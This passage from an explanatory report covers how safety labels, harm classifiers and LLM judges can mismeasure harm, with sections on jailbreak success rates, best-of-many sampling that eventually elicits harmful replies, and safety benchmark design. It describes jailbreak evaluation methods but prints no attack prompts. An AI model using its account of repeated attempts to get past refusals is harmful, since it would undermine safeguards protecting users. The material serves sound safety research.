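|---|---|---|
| Best | 89 | 77 |
| Errors depend only on the label | 63 | 55 |
| Worst | 59 | 51 |

Some developers correct their labels. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a classifier that checks a chatbot's reply as the chatbot writes it. Its developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors made by an intermediate version and attributed 19.4 percent to mislabeled test items and 18.1 percent to differences between a benchmark's policy and their own, with some errors counted under two causes. These figures depend on using the developers' policy as the standard, but they suggest that a good part of the measured error came from the labels.

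Errors can also depend on something irrelevant. The first version of the same classifier judged replies mostly by the prompt, probably because nearly all the unsafe replies in its training data were harmful from the first word. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of replies, each with a safe and an unsafe answer to the same prompt. It flagged only the unsafe answer in 13.9 percent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent.

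The false alarms of such a classifier are concentrated in safe answers to alarming questions. A false-positive rate measured on one collection of messages is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a collection with a different mix. Even after the developers reduced the problem, the false-positive rate ranged from 0 percent on one benchmark to 27 percent on another.

### Estimates of how common harm is

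Researchers also count labels to estimate how much harm there is. The earlier formula for the flagged share of comments in a thread, which adds correct and false flags, applies here too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the success rates of attacks on chatbots.

In the example, the share of messages with a positive label is 0.70 × 5 percent + 0.02 × 95 percent, or 5.4 percent. This is close to the true share of 5 percent only because the 190 harmless messages with a positive label roughly offset the 150 harmful ones without one. More than a third of the positive labels are wrong.

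The labeling errors no longer balance when the amount of harm changes. If the true share fell by half, to 2.5 percent, the labeled share would fall by slightly less than a third, from 5.4 to 3.7 percent. If harm disappeared, the labeled share would still be 2 percent. A platform that used these labels to evaluate a new policy would underestimate how much the policy reduced harm.

Let s and t again be the shares of harmful and harmless messages with a positive label. Rearranging the formula then gives a correction:

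True share = (observed share − t) / (s − t)

With the right error rates, this recovers the 5 percent exactly. But when harm is rare, the result depends heavily on t, the labels' false-positive rate. If the platform believed t was 1 percent instead of 2, it would calculate a true share of 6.4 percent, and if it believed t was 3 percent, it would get 3.6 percent.

### Rankings of classifiers and chatbots

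As with the posts mislabeled because of their dialect, a detector that flagged exactly the 500 harmful messages would have an F1 of only 0.67 against the rubric and rank below the ordinary classifier. Small differences between systems are also unreliable because two panels of three annotators often give a contested item opposite labels.

Safety rankings of chatbots depend on a judge, a program or language model that labels each reply as harmful or harmless. If the judge makes different mistakes on different chatbots, it can give equally safe ones different scores. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two chatbots that each give harmful replies to half of the test requests, and a judge that is 80 percent accurate on both. The judge can still report a harmful-reply rate of 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other. At those rates, it catches 90 percent of the first chatbot's harmful replies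 and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones, compared with 76 and 16 percent for the second. In a real case they cite, two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models.

A judge may also favor models from its own company. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four models judged one another's replies. GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge, and it also graded its own replies. Overall, the odds that a judge approved a reply were about 1.4 times as high when the reply came from its own company's model. Excluding judgments of same-company replies changed the ranking of the models. The new ranking isn't definitive either, because each model was then graded by a different set of three judges, some stricter than others.

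The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label six chatbots' replies to HarmBench's 400 requests, using twelve sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. Depending on the instructions, Claude labeled from 13.3 to 37.5 percent of the same DeepSeek V3 replies as harmful.

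DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve versions, and MiniMax M2 had the lowest or tied for it. The order of the models in between varied. For example, GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one version (7.9 versus 5.8 percent) and a lower one under another (15.0 versus 16.8 percent).

Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test, probably account for most of the change. Their measured rate of harmful replies moved by as much as 39.6 percentage points, while no other category moved by more than 5.4. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text does harm, so the judge's answers may have depended on small cues in the wording. The rate for harassment didn't change because the judge found no harmful replies in that category under any version. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which instructions were best.

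*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) similarly tested judges with reworded policies and found that verdicts on 2.9 to 7.4 percent of items switched between pass and fail. Even irrelevant additions, such as a version number, changed up to 10.5 percent of one judge's verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe.

Other studies found more stable rankings:

- In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, human raters and three judges ranked the models identically.
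- In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark of risks specific to Korean culture, the average success rate of attacks on one part of the test was 33.1 percent according to one judge and 24.0 percent according to another. The most and least vulnerable models stayed the same under four ways of using the two judges.
- In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which concerns AI that acts in the physical world, replacing the judge moved scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. Only models with very close scores changed places. The judges had reference answers and fixed criteria, which probably left them less to decide.

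Large differences between models are therefore more trustworthy than the rates. But the judges in each of these studies shared a rubric, so their agreement can't show that the ranking would stay the same under a better definition of harm.

### Thresholds

If a developer uses faulty labels to choose a classifier's threshold, the choice can be wrong even if the classifier is good.

Suppose the developer in the example considers lowering the threshold, which would flag 100 more messages. Of these, 60 are harmful, but only 20 have a positive label. The developer would reject the change because F1 against the rubric would fall from 0.87 to 0.83, even though F1 against the concept would rise from 0.59 to 0.64.

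Choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark can also distort results. Lenin and colleagues tested HaloGuard 2.0 on six English benchmarks and reported the macro F1, the plain average of the six F1 scores. They used the same rule on all six, because a classifier in use gets no information about which benchmark a message resembles. They found that tuning the threshold for each benchmark would have inflated the average by about three points.

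The best threshold for F1 depends on the share of unsafe replies, which varies from 17 to 57 percent across the benchmarks. Each benchmark also defines "unsafe" differently, so a separate threshold for each one lets a classifier adapt to its labels without getting better at recognizing harm.

Three points are enough to change the ranking. HaloGuard 2.0 averages 83.63, and the next two models each average 83.57. WildGuard, with 81.4, would move from fifth place to first if only its score rose by three points. HaloGuard's lead is also uncertain because its developers chose their rule using the same benchmarks. When they chose it on half of each benchmark and tested it on the other half, it averaged 83.3, slightly below the next two models.

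### What counts as a successful jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of getting a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge considers the jailbreak successful. Early studies often counted any reply as a success if it lacked a refusal phrase such as "I can't help with that".

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that a reply can avoid refusing and still tell an attacker nothing useful. Their judge scores each reply as follows:

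Score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings range from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but has no substance scores 0, the same as a refusal.

The table compares several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Rank correlation measures how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

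| Judge | Average difference from people's scores (0–1 scale) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench's classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases tended to rank jailbreaks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues explain that jailbreaks which overcome a chatbot's refusals also tend to make its answers worse. The moderation service looks for harmful language, so it can miss a dangerous answer that is politely worded.

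The choice of judge still affects the results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open models, using 50 requests. The table gives the success rates for two of the jailbreaks and the average for all eight.

| Judge | One jailbreak (%) | Another jailbreak (%) | Average of eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 96.0 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
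| Trained classifier | 62.7 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's criteria | 2.7 | 37.3 | 26.8 |

The first jailbreak ranks first of the eight according to two judges and last according to the third. The researchers read 50 of its final replies and found that 31 only restated the request in English, which supports the third judge's low figure. But they had no independent labels for the other results, and the second jailbreak shows that no judge was always the strictest.

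Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two human-labeled datasets. On the dataset of 400 replies, F1 ranged from 81.2 percent for JailbreakBench's judge to 92.5 percent for JADES, which breaks each request into smaller questions. In the other dataset, which leaves out refusals, people considered 73 of the 330 replies (22 percent) successful.

JailbreakBench's judge correctly labeled 85.5 percent of the replies in the second dataset, and its scores imply that it would report a success rate of 26 percent. That rate is close to the one based on human labels, even though 30 of the 85 replies the judge counted as successes were failures according to those labels. A researcher who used the judge's labels to train a classifier, or to study what successful attacks have in common, would be using many mislabeled examples.

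The judges also use different definitions of success. One counts incomplete or fictionalized help as success, while another requires a sufficiently complete answer. Mu counted partial success as success, which fits the first definition better. Each dataset came from the developers of one of the six judges, although JADES did best on both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges' accuracy often falls close to chance. That result applies to difficult cases. People labeled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The main comparison also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Labelers counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work.

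*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add the real ones the judge missed. In the example with 10,000 messages, the classifier flags 5.8 percent with 55 percent precision, so the corrected rate would be 3.2 percent, although the true share is 5 percent.

### More attempts, more apparent successes

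Researchers often count a request as a success if any of several attempts works. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the 50 requests without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, the success rate was zero under all three judging methods. With 100 replies per request, it was 100 percent using the search for refusal phrases, 80 percent using the trained classifier and 50 percent using the language model. An informal reading of the replies gave a rate of about 42 percent.

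Some of this increase is a real safety problem, since users can ask again. But repeated attempts also make a judging error more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 1 percent of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published comparison in which a new jailbreak had a success rate of 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The new method could use the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older one had a single reply. The two rates therefore measure different things and wouldn't be comparable even with a perfect judge.

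The requests used to test a model also need valid labels. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another study had labeled forbidden, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. That study reported attack success rates above 80 percent for political requests on two OpenAI models. Answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten political requests, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. The study therefore counted helpful answers to legitimate questions as successful attacks.

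### What 210 safety benchmarks measure

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 (81 percent) test only predefined risks. Another 33 look for new examples of risks that researchers already expect. Binary rates, such as the share of harmful replies, are the only or main result in 166 benchmarks (79 percent). Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

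A fixed list of known risks is useful for checking whether a new version of a chatbot has become worse. It gives much weaker support to a claim that the chatbot is safe in use, partly because a benchmark's mix of requests differs from what people ask. Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and the mix of requests in WildChat. The paper's main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, so the figures below follow the appendix.

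| Category | Refusal rate (%) | Share of real requests (%) | Estimated unrefused requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8 | 0.05 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1 | 0.14 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8 | 0.79 | 1,201 |
| Sexual content | 80.6 | 5.93 | 11,504 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content differ by about four percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold. An average refusal rate would not show these differences.

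The estimates depend on labels from both AIR 2024 and WildChat. They assume that "sexual content" means the same thing in both, and that the chatbot refuses ordinary requests as often as test requests. They count every request the chatbot didn't refuse, whether or not its answer was harmful. They also leave out severity, so the low figure for self-harm doesn't mean it is the least serious problem.

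Estimates of harm also depend on the number of users. In an illustrative test of replies to teenagers about suicide attempts, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies in 12.5 percent of cases. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as great, mainly because they assumed far more teenagers used it. A language model assigned the labels, and it agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of a 30-item sample.

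Errors in the labels carry through to estimates based on them. Yu and colleagues estimate that a medium-sized platform faces a yearly copyright liability of about $10,000. They multiply the chatbot's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright requests, 0.6 percent, by the number of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit and the typical damages. If a stricter judge put the failure rate at 6 percent for the same replies, the estimate would be about $100,000. Zhang found that rewording the judge's instructions also changed results most in the copyright category.

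## How to test whether labels measure the concept

The formula that corrects a count of harmful messages requires the labels' error rates, which nobody can measure exactly without knowing which messages are really harmful. But developers can use a method from educational testing to check whether their labels support a particular claim.

### Validation as an argument

In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) complained that experts had explained how to collect each kind of validity evidence but had given little advice on which kind a particular test needed. Test developers could therefore collect whatever was easiest and treat it as a complete answer. Such evidence can look good without showing whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. Agreement between annotators is often this kind of evidence, because it is easy to calculate and a project can report it without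 stating what the labels are supposed to show.

In Kane's method, the developer first writes out the interpretive argument, the chain of inferences and assumptions that leads from a score to a conclusion or decision. The developer then builds a validity argument, the case for believing that chain. The most valuable evidence concerns the assumptions that look most doubtful at the start.

### A harassment claim and a privacy claim

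Suppose a platform labels individual comments for harassment, hides the ones it flags from the people they address, and claims that this protects people from harassment. Suppose also that a company masks every labeled identifier in its customer-support messages before sharing them with a contractor, and claims that the contractor can't find out who the customers are.

| Claim | Assumption | Evidence against it |
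|---|---|---|
| Harassment | The rubric covers what people experience as harassment | People describe harassment that fits no rule |
| Harassment | Annotators respond to the features in the rubric | Labels change when only the dialect changes |
| Harassment | One comment is enough to judge | Labels change when annotators see the whole exchange |
| Harassment | Hiding the comments helps the people they address | Those people are as distressed as before |
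| Privacy | The listed identifiers are what reveals a customer | Readers can name customers from masked messages |
| Privacy | The labels mark every listed identifier | A fresh reading finds unmarked ones |
| Privacy | The contractor knows little about the customers | The contractor has a customer list to compare |

For harassment, the weakest assumption is probably that a single comment is enough to identify it, since harassment often consists of repetition. A study of agreement on single comments would not test this assumption. For privacy, the weakest assumption is that only the listed identifiers reveal a customer. Attackers have matched most medical records to patients after software removed the direct identifiers, so the company should try such an attack before it pays for more careful labeling. If the attack succeeds, better labels for the same identifiers won't make the claim valid.

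The company could then narrow its claim to say that the masked messages contain none of the listed identifiers. This is much easier to support because it depends only on whether the labels mark every such identifier.

Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, describe five sources of validity evidence: a test's content, the reasoning behind people's answers, the test's internal structure, its relations to other variables, and the consequences of using it.

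### Expert review of a rubric

In one of Sireci and Benítez's examples, reading teachers rated from 1 to 6 how well each question on an adult reading test measured its intended objective. About 73 percent of the questions had a median rating of at least 4, and the rest needed revision or removal.

A platform could ask moderators and people who have experienced harassment to rate each rule and worked example in its rubric. For a privacy classifier, a company could ask re-identification specialists how often each kind of detail singles someone out. Such reviews are fairly cheap. But experts who rate an existing list can easily overlook what is missing from it, so it helps to ask them for their own examples before showing them the list.

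### Testing a definition of erasure

Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, using a definition of erasure that Corvi and colleagues wrote for evaluating AI systems. Roughly, the definition covers speech that disempowers social groups by treating people as more alike than they are, and so entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. It comes with six "equalizing" patterns, such as minimizing a group's suffering or dismissing its particular needs, and six "homogenizing" patterns, such as conflating two groups or denying that a group exists.

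The researchers held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 adults. Each workshop had six activities:

1. Participants saw one to three examples of erasure, without hearing the term, and wrote similar examples from their own experience.
2. They heard the term and proposed definitions.
3. They wrote examples of speech that they thought caused erasure.
4. They labeled prepared examples as erasure, as harmful but not erasure, or as not harmful.
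5. They read and annotated the definition and its patterns.
6. They discussed longer scenarios involving AI systems.

Participants largely confirmed the definition. Before reading it, they described erasure as something that affects whole groups and reinforces their disadvantage. Many of their examples matched patterns in the definition. One participant was told "you're a Chinese guy" after identifying as Taiwanese, which fits the pattern of failing to recognize a group.

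However, participants produced examples of only six of the twelve patterns. They accepted the other six when they read them. This is weaker evidence, because Nguyen and colleagues found that people tend to say a finished definition looks reasonable.

The labeling activity showed that the definition of erasure had unclear boundaries. Participants often labeled "No straight people are allowed here" as harmful but not erasure, because straight people are a dominant group. They considered a women-only event exclusionary but not erasure, unless the announcement also told trans women to make their own spaces. The definition refers to harmful hierarchies but doesn't specify which ones count, so two annotators could follow it faithfully and still disagree. Participants also debated whether the label should depend on the speaker's identity, a criterion that is hard to apply to a chatbot.

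They described several kinds of erasure that the definition misses:

- **Uncredited contributions.** One example was the sale of mahjong to white audiences as an original creation.
- **Omission.** Leaving out or compressing information can determine which version of events people accept.
- **Patterns across many outputs.** A chatbot might put a heterosexual couple in every love story. Each story could be unobjectionable, so labels on single stories would never record the problem.
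- **Dismissive labels.** Calling someone a "conspiracy theorist" or "MAGA" can end a discussion before anyone has considered what the person said.

A gap does not always mean the definition is at fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding uncredited contributions to the definition, but they leave open whether to include dismissive labels, because many of these labels refer to political positions rather than marginalized groups. Participants may use "erasure" more broadly than a useful measure should.

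The 23 participants were a narrow group who leaned politically liberal, and 17 of them were aged 25 to 34. The researchers stopped before writing annotation guidelines, so nobody knows whether a revised definition would produce better labels. Paying the participants $75 each cost $1,725, but recording, transcribing and coding the discussions takes researchers much longer than calculating agreement between annotators. For teams with less time, Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping at least the personal examples, the labeling exercise and the review of the definition.

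### How labelers reach their answers

Sireci and Benítez describe interviews with people who had rated how important family was to them. Spanish participants included extended family, while Dutch participants thought mainly of their households, because the Dutch word in the question refers to the nuclear family. The same rating therefore meant different things in the two countries, and no one could have learned this from the ratings alone.

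Interviews with annotators could reveal that they chose the same label for different reasons. Two annotators might both label a comment as harassment, one because it contains a threat and the other because it contains a swear word. They will disagree about a polite threat. Interviews are slow, though, and people can't always explain their own judgments accurately.

A labeling model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached a label, so developers can instead edit the text and check whether the label changes. If a comment is labeled harassment because it contains a threat, removing the threat should change the label, but removing a swear word should not. Chen and colleagues tested judges of scientific claims this way and argue for reporting the responses to the two kinds of edit separately. A model that gave every comment the same label would be perfectly stable under irrelevant edits,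 but it would also fail to respond to relevant ones.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tests hate speech classifiers built on language models by changing the identity group in a sentence and comparing the classifiers' rationales. It reports that the classifiers don't measure the same thing for every group.

### Privacy Filter's corrected benchmark

While correcting the PII-Masking-300k benchmark, OpenAI tested whether its labels marked every identifier. After an automatic clean-up removed labels from placeholders such as "Unknown", OpenAI reviewed Privacy Filter's apparent errors and found that many were real identifiers that had no labels.

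OpenAI had GPT-5.4 examine every span that Privacy Filter had flagged but the dataset had not labeled. GPT-5.4 read the full example and chose between "missing label" and "undecided". It judged about 10,000 spans to be missing labels, spread across about 8,000 examples (roughly a sixth of the test set). Human reviewers checked 100 spans and agreed with GPT-5.4 every time. When OpenAI excluded the missing labels from the scoring, Privacy Filter's F1 rose from 0.960 to 0.974.

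OpenAI also asked a reasoning model to review spans that the dataset labeled but Privacy Filter did not flag. Human reviewers agreed with only 85 percent of the model's decisions, so OpenAI did not apply them.

| | Labeled in the dataset | Not labeled in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by Privacy Filter** | Automatic clean-up only | Reviewed and corrected |
| **Not flagged by Privacy Filter** | Reviewed but not corrected | Not reviewed |

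The two reviews covered only cases where the detector and the dataset disagreed. Correcting a label in those cases can only raise the detector's score, because it removes an apparent mistake. The errors that would lower the score are in cases where the detector and the dataset agreed, and include identifiers that both missed and harmless strings that both marked, such as a product's launch date.

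Suppose a test set contains 1,000 real identifiers and the dataset labels 900 of them. A detector flags 855 of those 900 and 60 of the 100 unlabeled ones. Reviewers who check the detector's flags will find the 60 but cannot find the other 40, which neither the dataset nor the detector marked. Excluding the 60 from scoring gives a recall of 855 out of 900, or 95 percent, but true recall is 915 out of 1,000, or 91.5 percent.

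Labelers and classifiers are both most likely to miss identifiers that are hard to recognize. For Privacy Filter, these may include phone numbers with no clue before them. In OpenAI's stress tests, it detected 91.9 percent of phone numbers that followed a clue such as "my home landline number", 57.4 percent of those that came before the clue and 31.8 percent of those without one. If whoever labeled the dataset relied on the same clues, they would tend to miss the same numbers as Privacy Filter. Some of those misses may be correct under a stricter rubric, because Hsu and Berlin would not label a bare string of digits as a phone number.

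Reviewers agreed with the model on all 100 spans they checked. If those spans were a random sample, OpenAI can be 95 percent confident that reviewers would reject fewer than about 3 percent of the model's 10,000 "missing label" decisions, or about 300. The rise in precision is therefore probably real. But the check can't establish that the corrected labels are complete, and the lower agreement in the reverse review shows that the model's accuracy on one kind of span doesn't mean it is equally accurate on another.

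The reviewers also marked whether they agreed with a decision the model had already made. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which concerns AI in education, cites research in which people labeled less accurately after seeing a wrong suggestion from a language model. It also warns of circular validation, in which one AI system checks another and creates a false sense of accuracy. That is a risk here because a GPT-5 family model supplied some of Privacy Filter's training labels, GPT-5.4 then reviewed the filter's flags, and the two models may apply similar standards for what counts as private.

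Relabeling a random sample from scratch avoids most of these problems. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) checked Google's moderation labels on 500 comments, 100 from each of four kinds of violation and 100 that raters had labeled harmless. Two researchers labeled each comment independently, and a third helped settle disagreements. The researchers could also answer that context was missing.

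| Original label | Researchers disputed it (%) | Too little context to tell (%) | Researchers confirmed it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8 | 15 | 77 |
| Harassment | 2 | 7 | 91 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 8 | 90 |
| Election misinformation | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Violent extremism | 0 | 4 | 96 |

Most of the disputed labels were negative, so a review of flagged comments would have missed them. When harm is rare, an 8 percent error rate among negative labels can mean that a large share of violations are unlabeled. If 100 of 1,000 comments were correctly labeled positive and 8 percent of the other 900 were unlabeled violations, the labels would cover only 100 of 172 violations, or 58 percent.

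The 8 percent figure comes from a sample of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 4 to 15 percent. The researchers were also not trained moderators and saw less context than the original raters. Thomas and colleagues therefore kept the original labels as ground truth.

To check Privacy Filter's benchmark in this way, people would mark identifiers in randomly chosen texts without seeing the labels or the detector's flags. If one text in 100 contained an identifier that both the labels and the detector had missed, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Estimating the rate precisely would take many more texts, which makes this kind of check expensive.

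### Unstable and overlapping criteria

Evidence about internal structure shows whether the parts of a measure relate to one another as its definition implies. Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, propose a way to check this before a team commits to final labels. They break each category into yes-or-no criteria, have several labelers apply every criterion to every item, and look for two problems: criteria on which labelers split almost evenly, and items that meet criteria from supposedly separate categories.

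They tried the method on 4,699 sentences from commercial documents. The task was to decide which of three kinds of selling point a sentence contained, if any: performance, user experience and brand, or safety and obligations. Each kind had three criteria, and five language models applied all nine. For each criterion, the researchers calculated:

Near-tie rate = sentences with 2 or 3 yes votes / sentences with at least 1 yes vote

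Sentences with no yes votes are left out. Otherwise, a rare criterion would look reliable just because the models agree that it is usually absent. "Mandatory requirement" had the highest near-tie rate, 38.2 percent, and all five models said yes in only 20.1 percent of the sentences where at least one did. Rair and colleagues suggest that the wording did not specify whether "mandatory" meant legally, contractually or operationally required. "Perceived quality" was clearer, with all five models saying yes in 44.9 percent of the sentences where at least one did.

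They measured overlap between categories as:

Overlap rate = sentences with at least 2 categories / sentences with at least 1 category

The result was 44.6 percent, although the task allowed only one category per sentence. One yes from any model counted a category as present, so stray answers inflate this figure. Rair and colleagues report that the main pattern remained when they required more votes.

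Five procurement experts then labeled 500 sentences, including 111 repeats. Both the experts and the models had the most trouble separating performance from user experience.

| Pair of categories | Experts split between them (%) | Models found both (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance and user experience | 37.5 | 83.8 |
| Performance and safety | 16.5 | 44.4 |
| User experience and safety | 14.9 | 50.7 |

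The method correctly identified the worst boundary but ranked the other two in the wrong order. Three pairs are too few to show how well the method predicts human disagreement, and the study did not cover harm or privacy.

The same check would work for a rubric such as Cisco's harassment constitution, whose three required elements are already close to yes-or-no questions. If labelers split evenly on "hostile personal intent", the passage defining it needs revision. It can also help to measure the overlap between two categories in both directions. Suppose 100 messages are hateful, 300 are discriminatory and 90 are both. Then 90 percent of the hateful messages are discriminatory, but only 30 percent of the discriminatory ones are hateful. Merging the categories because they often overlap would hide the 210 messages that discriminate without expressing hatred.

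Rair and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a split comes from a vague criterion or from a legitimate difference of opinion. It also can't detect a missing criterion, so a rule that only looks for listed slurs would pass easily. Their test required about 211,000 yes-or-no answers, which is practical for language models but not for most human teams.

### Statistical models of benchmark scores

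*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) looks for structure in the scores of many models on many benchmarks. If several benchmarks measure the same ability, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain such correlations with a few hidden quantities. With language models, however, the main hidden quantity is often just model size, because larger models do better on almost everything.

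Kearns's "structured capabilities" model separates the two by letting size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It fitted scores from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than an approach based on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size.

Kearns studied general abilities, but the approach could show whether several hate speech benchmarks have something in common beyond general language ability. It would require scores from many classifiers on many benchmarks, so it can't validate a single new dataset. It also can't identify what the benchmarks have in common. If all of them mislabel the same dialect, that mistake will be part of what they share.

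### Similar measures and neighboring concepts

A valid label should agree with other measures of its concept (convergent evidence) and agree less with measures of different concepts (discriminant evidence). Sireci and Benítez illustrate this with 178 students who took two sets of reading and mathematics tests. Scores on the two reading tests had a correlation of 0.73, and scores on the two mathematics tests had a correlation of 0.67. Correlations between reading and mathematics scores were lower, at 0.45 to 0.50.

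Harm classifiers often disagree with one another. *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared four of them on the same benchmarks and found that kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs. Some of this disagreement may be legitimate, since a classifier that detects rude language and one that detects dangerous instructions should give different answers. A few pairs agreed more, with kappa reaching 0.38, but the paper attributes this to similar training data or design rather than consensus about harm. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), agreement between indicators supports validity only if there is a good explanation of why they measure the intended property.

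*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) provides discriminant evidence by testing whether a toxicity score could separate texts that stigmatize mental illness from other texts. A randomly chosen stigmatizing text scored higher than a randomly chosen other text only about 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ratings of sentiment and hate speech were not significantly related to stigma. These results are convincing evidence that the stigma labels record something other than rudeness or negativity only if the labels also agree with another measure of stigma, because random labels would be unrelated to toxicity too.

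For the harassment label, the platform could ask the people addressed whether they felt harassed, then check that the labels correlate more strongly with their answers than with profanity or anger. For the privacy label, the company could have specialists rate how identifiable each customer is, then check that the labels correlate more strongly with those ratings than with the number of digits in a message.

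### Outcomes outside the text

Researchers seldom check labels against what happens to people afterward. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) audited published measures of social concepts, including a 2021 dataset of implicit hate speech on Twitter. The dataset had a developed definition, reported reliability, and partial evidence that its labels agreed with similar measures and differed from measures of neighboring concepts. It had no evidence that the labels predicted any outcome, because its creators had mainly tested how well models reproduced the labels.

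A platform could test whether people who receive comments labeled as harassment later report the sender, block the sender or stop posting. These outcomes are imperfect standards, since many people never report harassment and organized groups sometimes report people they dislike. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left comparison with an established standard out of its validity checks because none exists for its concepts. The lack of an established standard is a good reason not to treat user reports as the true answer, but they can still count as one piece of evidence among several.

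The outcome used to test a label also needs checking. Perspective links toxicity to people leaving a discussion, but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) describes evidence that the same toxic comment can drive some readers away and draw others in, depending on their relationship to it. A comment that provokes a long argument may be just as toxic as one that ends a conversation. The paper also found that researchers had used the toxicity score to study hate speech and political incivility, sometimes without acknowledging that these differ from toxicity. Showing that the score predicts whether readers leave would not support either of those uses.

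Privacy labels have a better outcome to predict, because an attacker's guess about someone's identity is either right or wrong. The company could have attackers try to identify consenting customers from their messages, first with the labeled identifiers visible and then with them masked. If masking barely lowers the success rate, the labels mark the wrong details. Masking with Presidio had this weakness in Wen and Li's test on interviews.

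The effects of acting on a label need a separate study, because a label can predict distress even if hiding the comment doesn't relieve it. The platform could hide labeled comments for a randomly chosen half of its users and compare how both halves are doing a few months later. It would also have to check that it wasn't hiding victims' own reports of abuse. This experiment is the most direct test of the platform's claim, but it leaves half the users seeing comments the platform believes are harmful.
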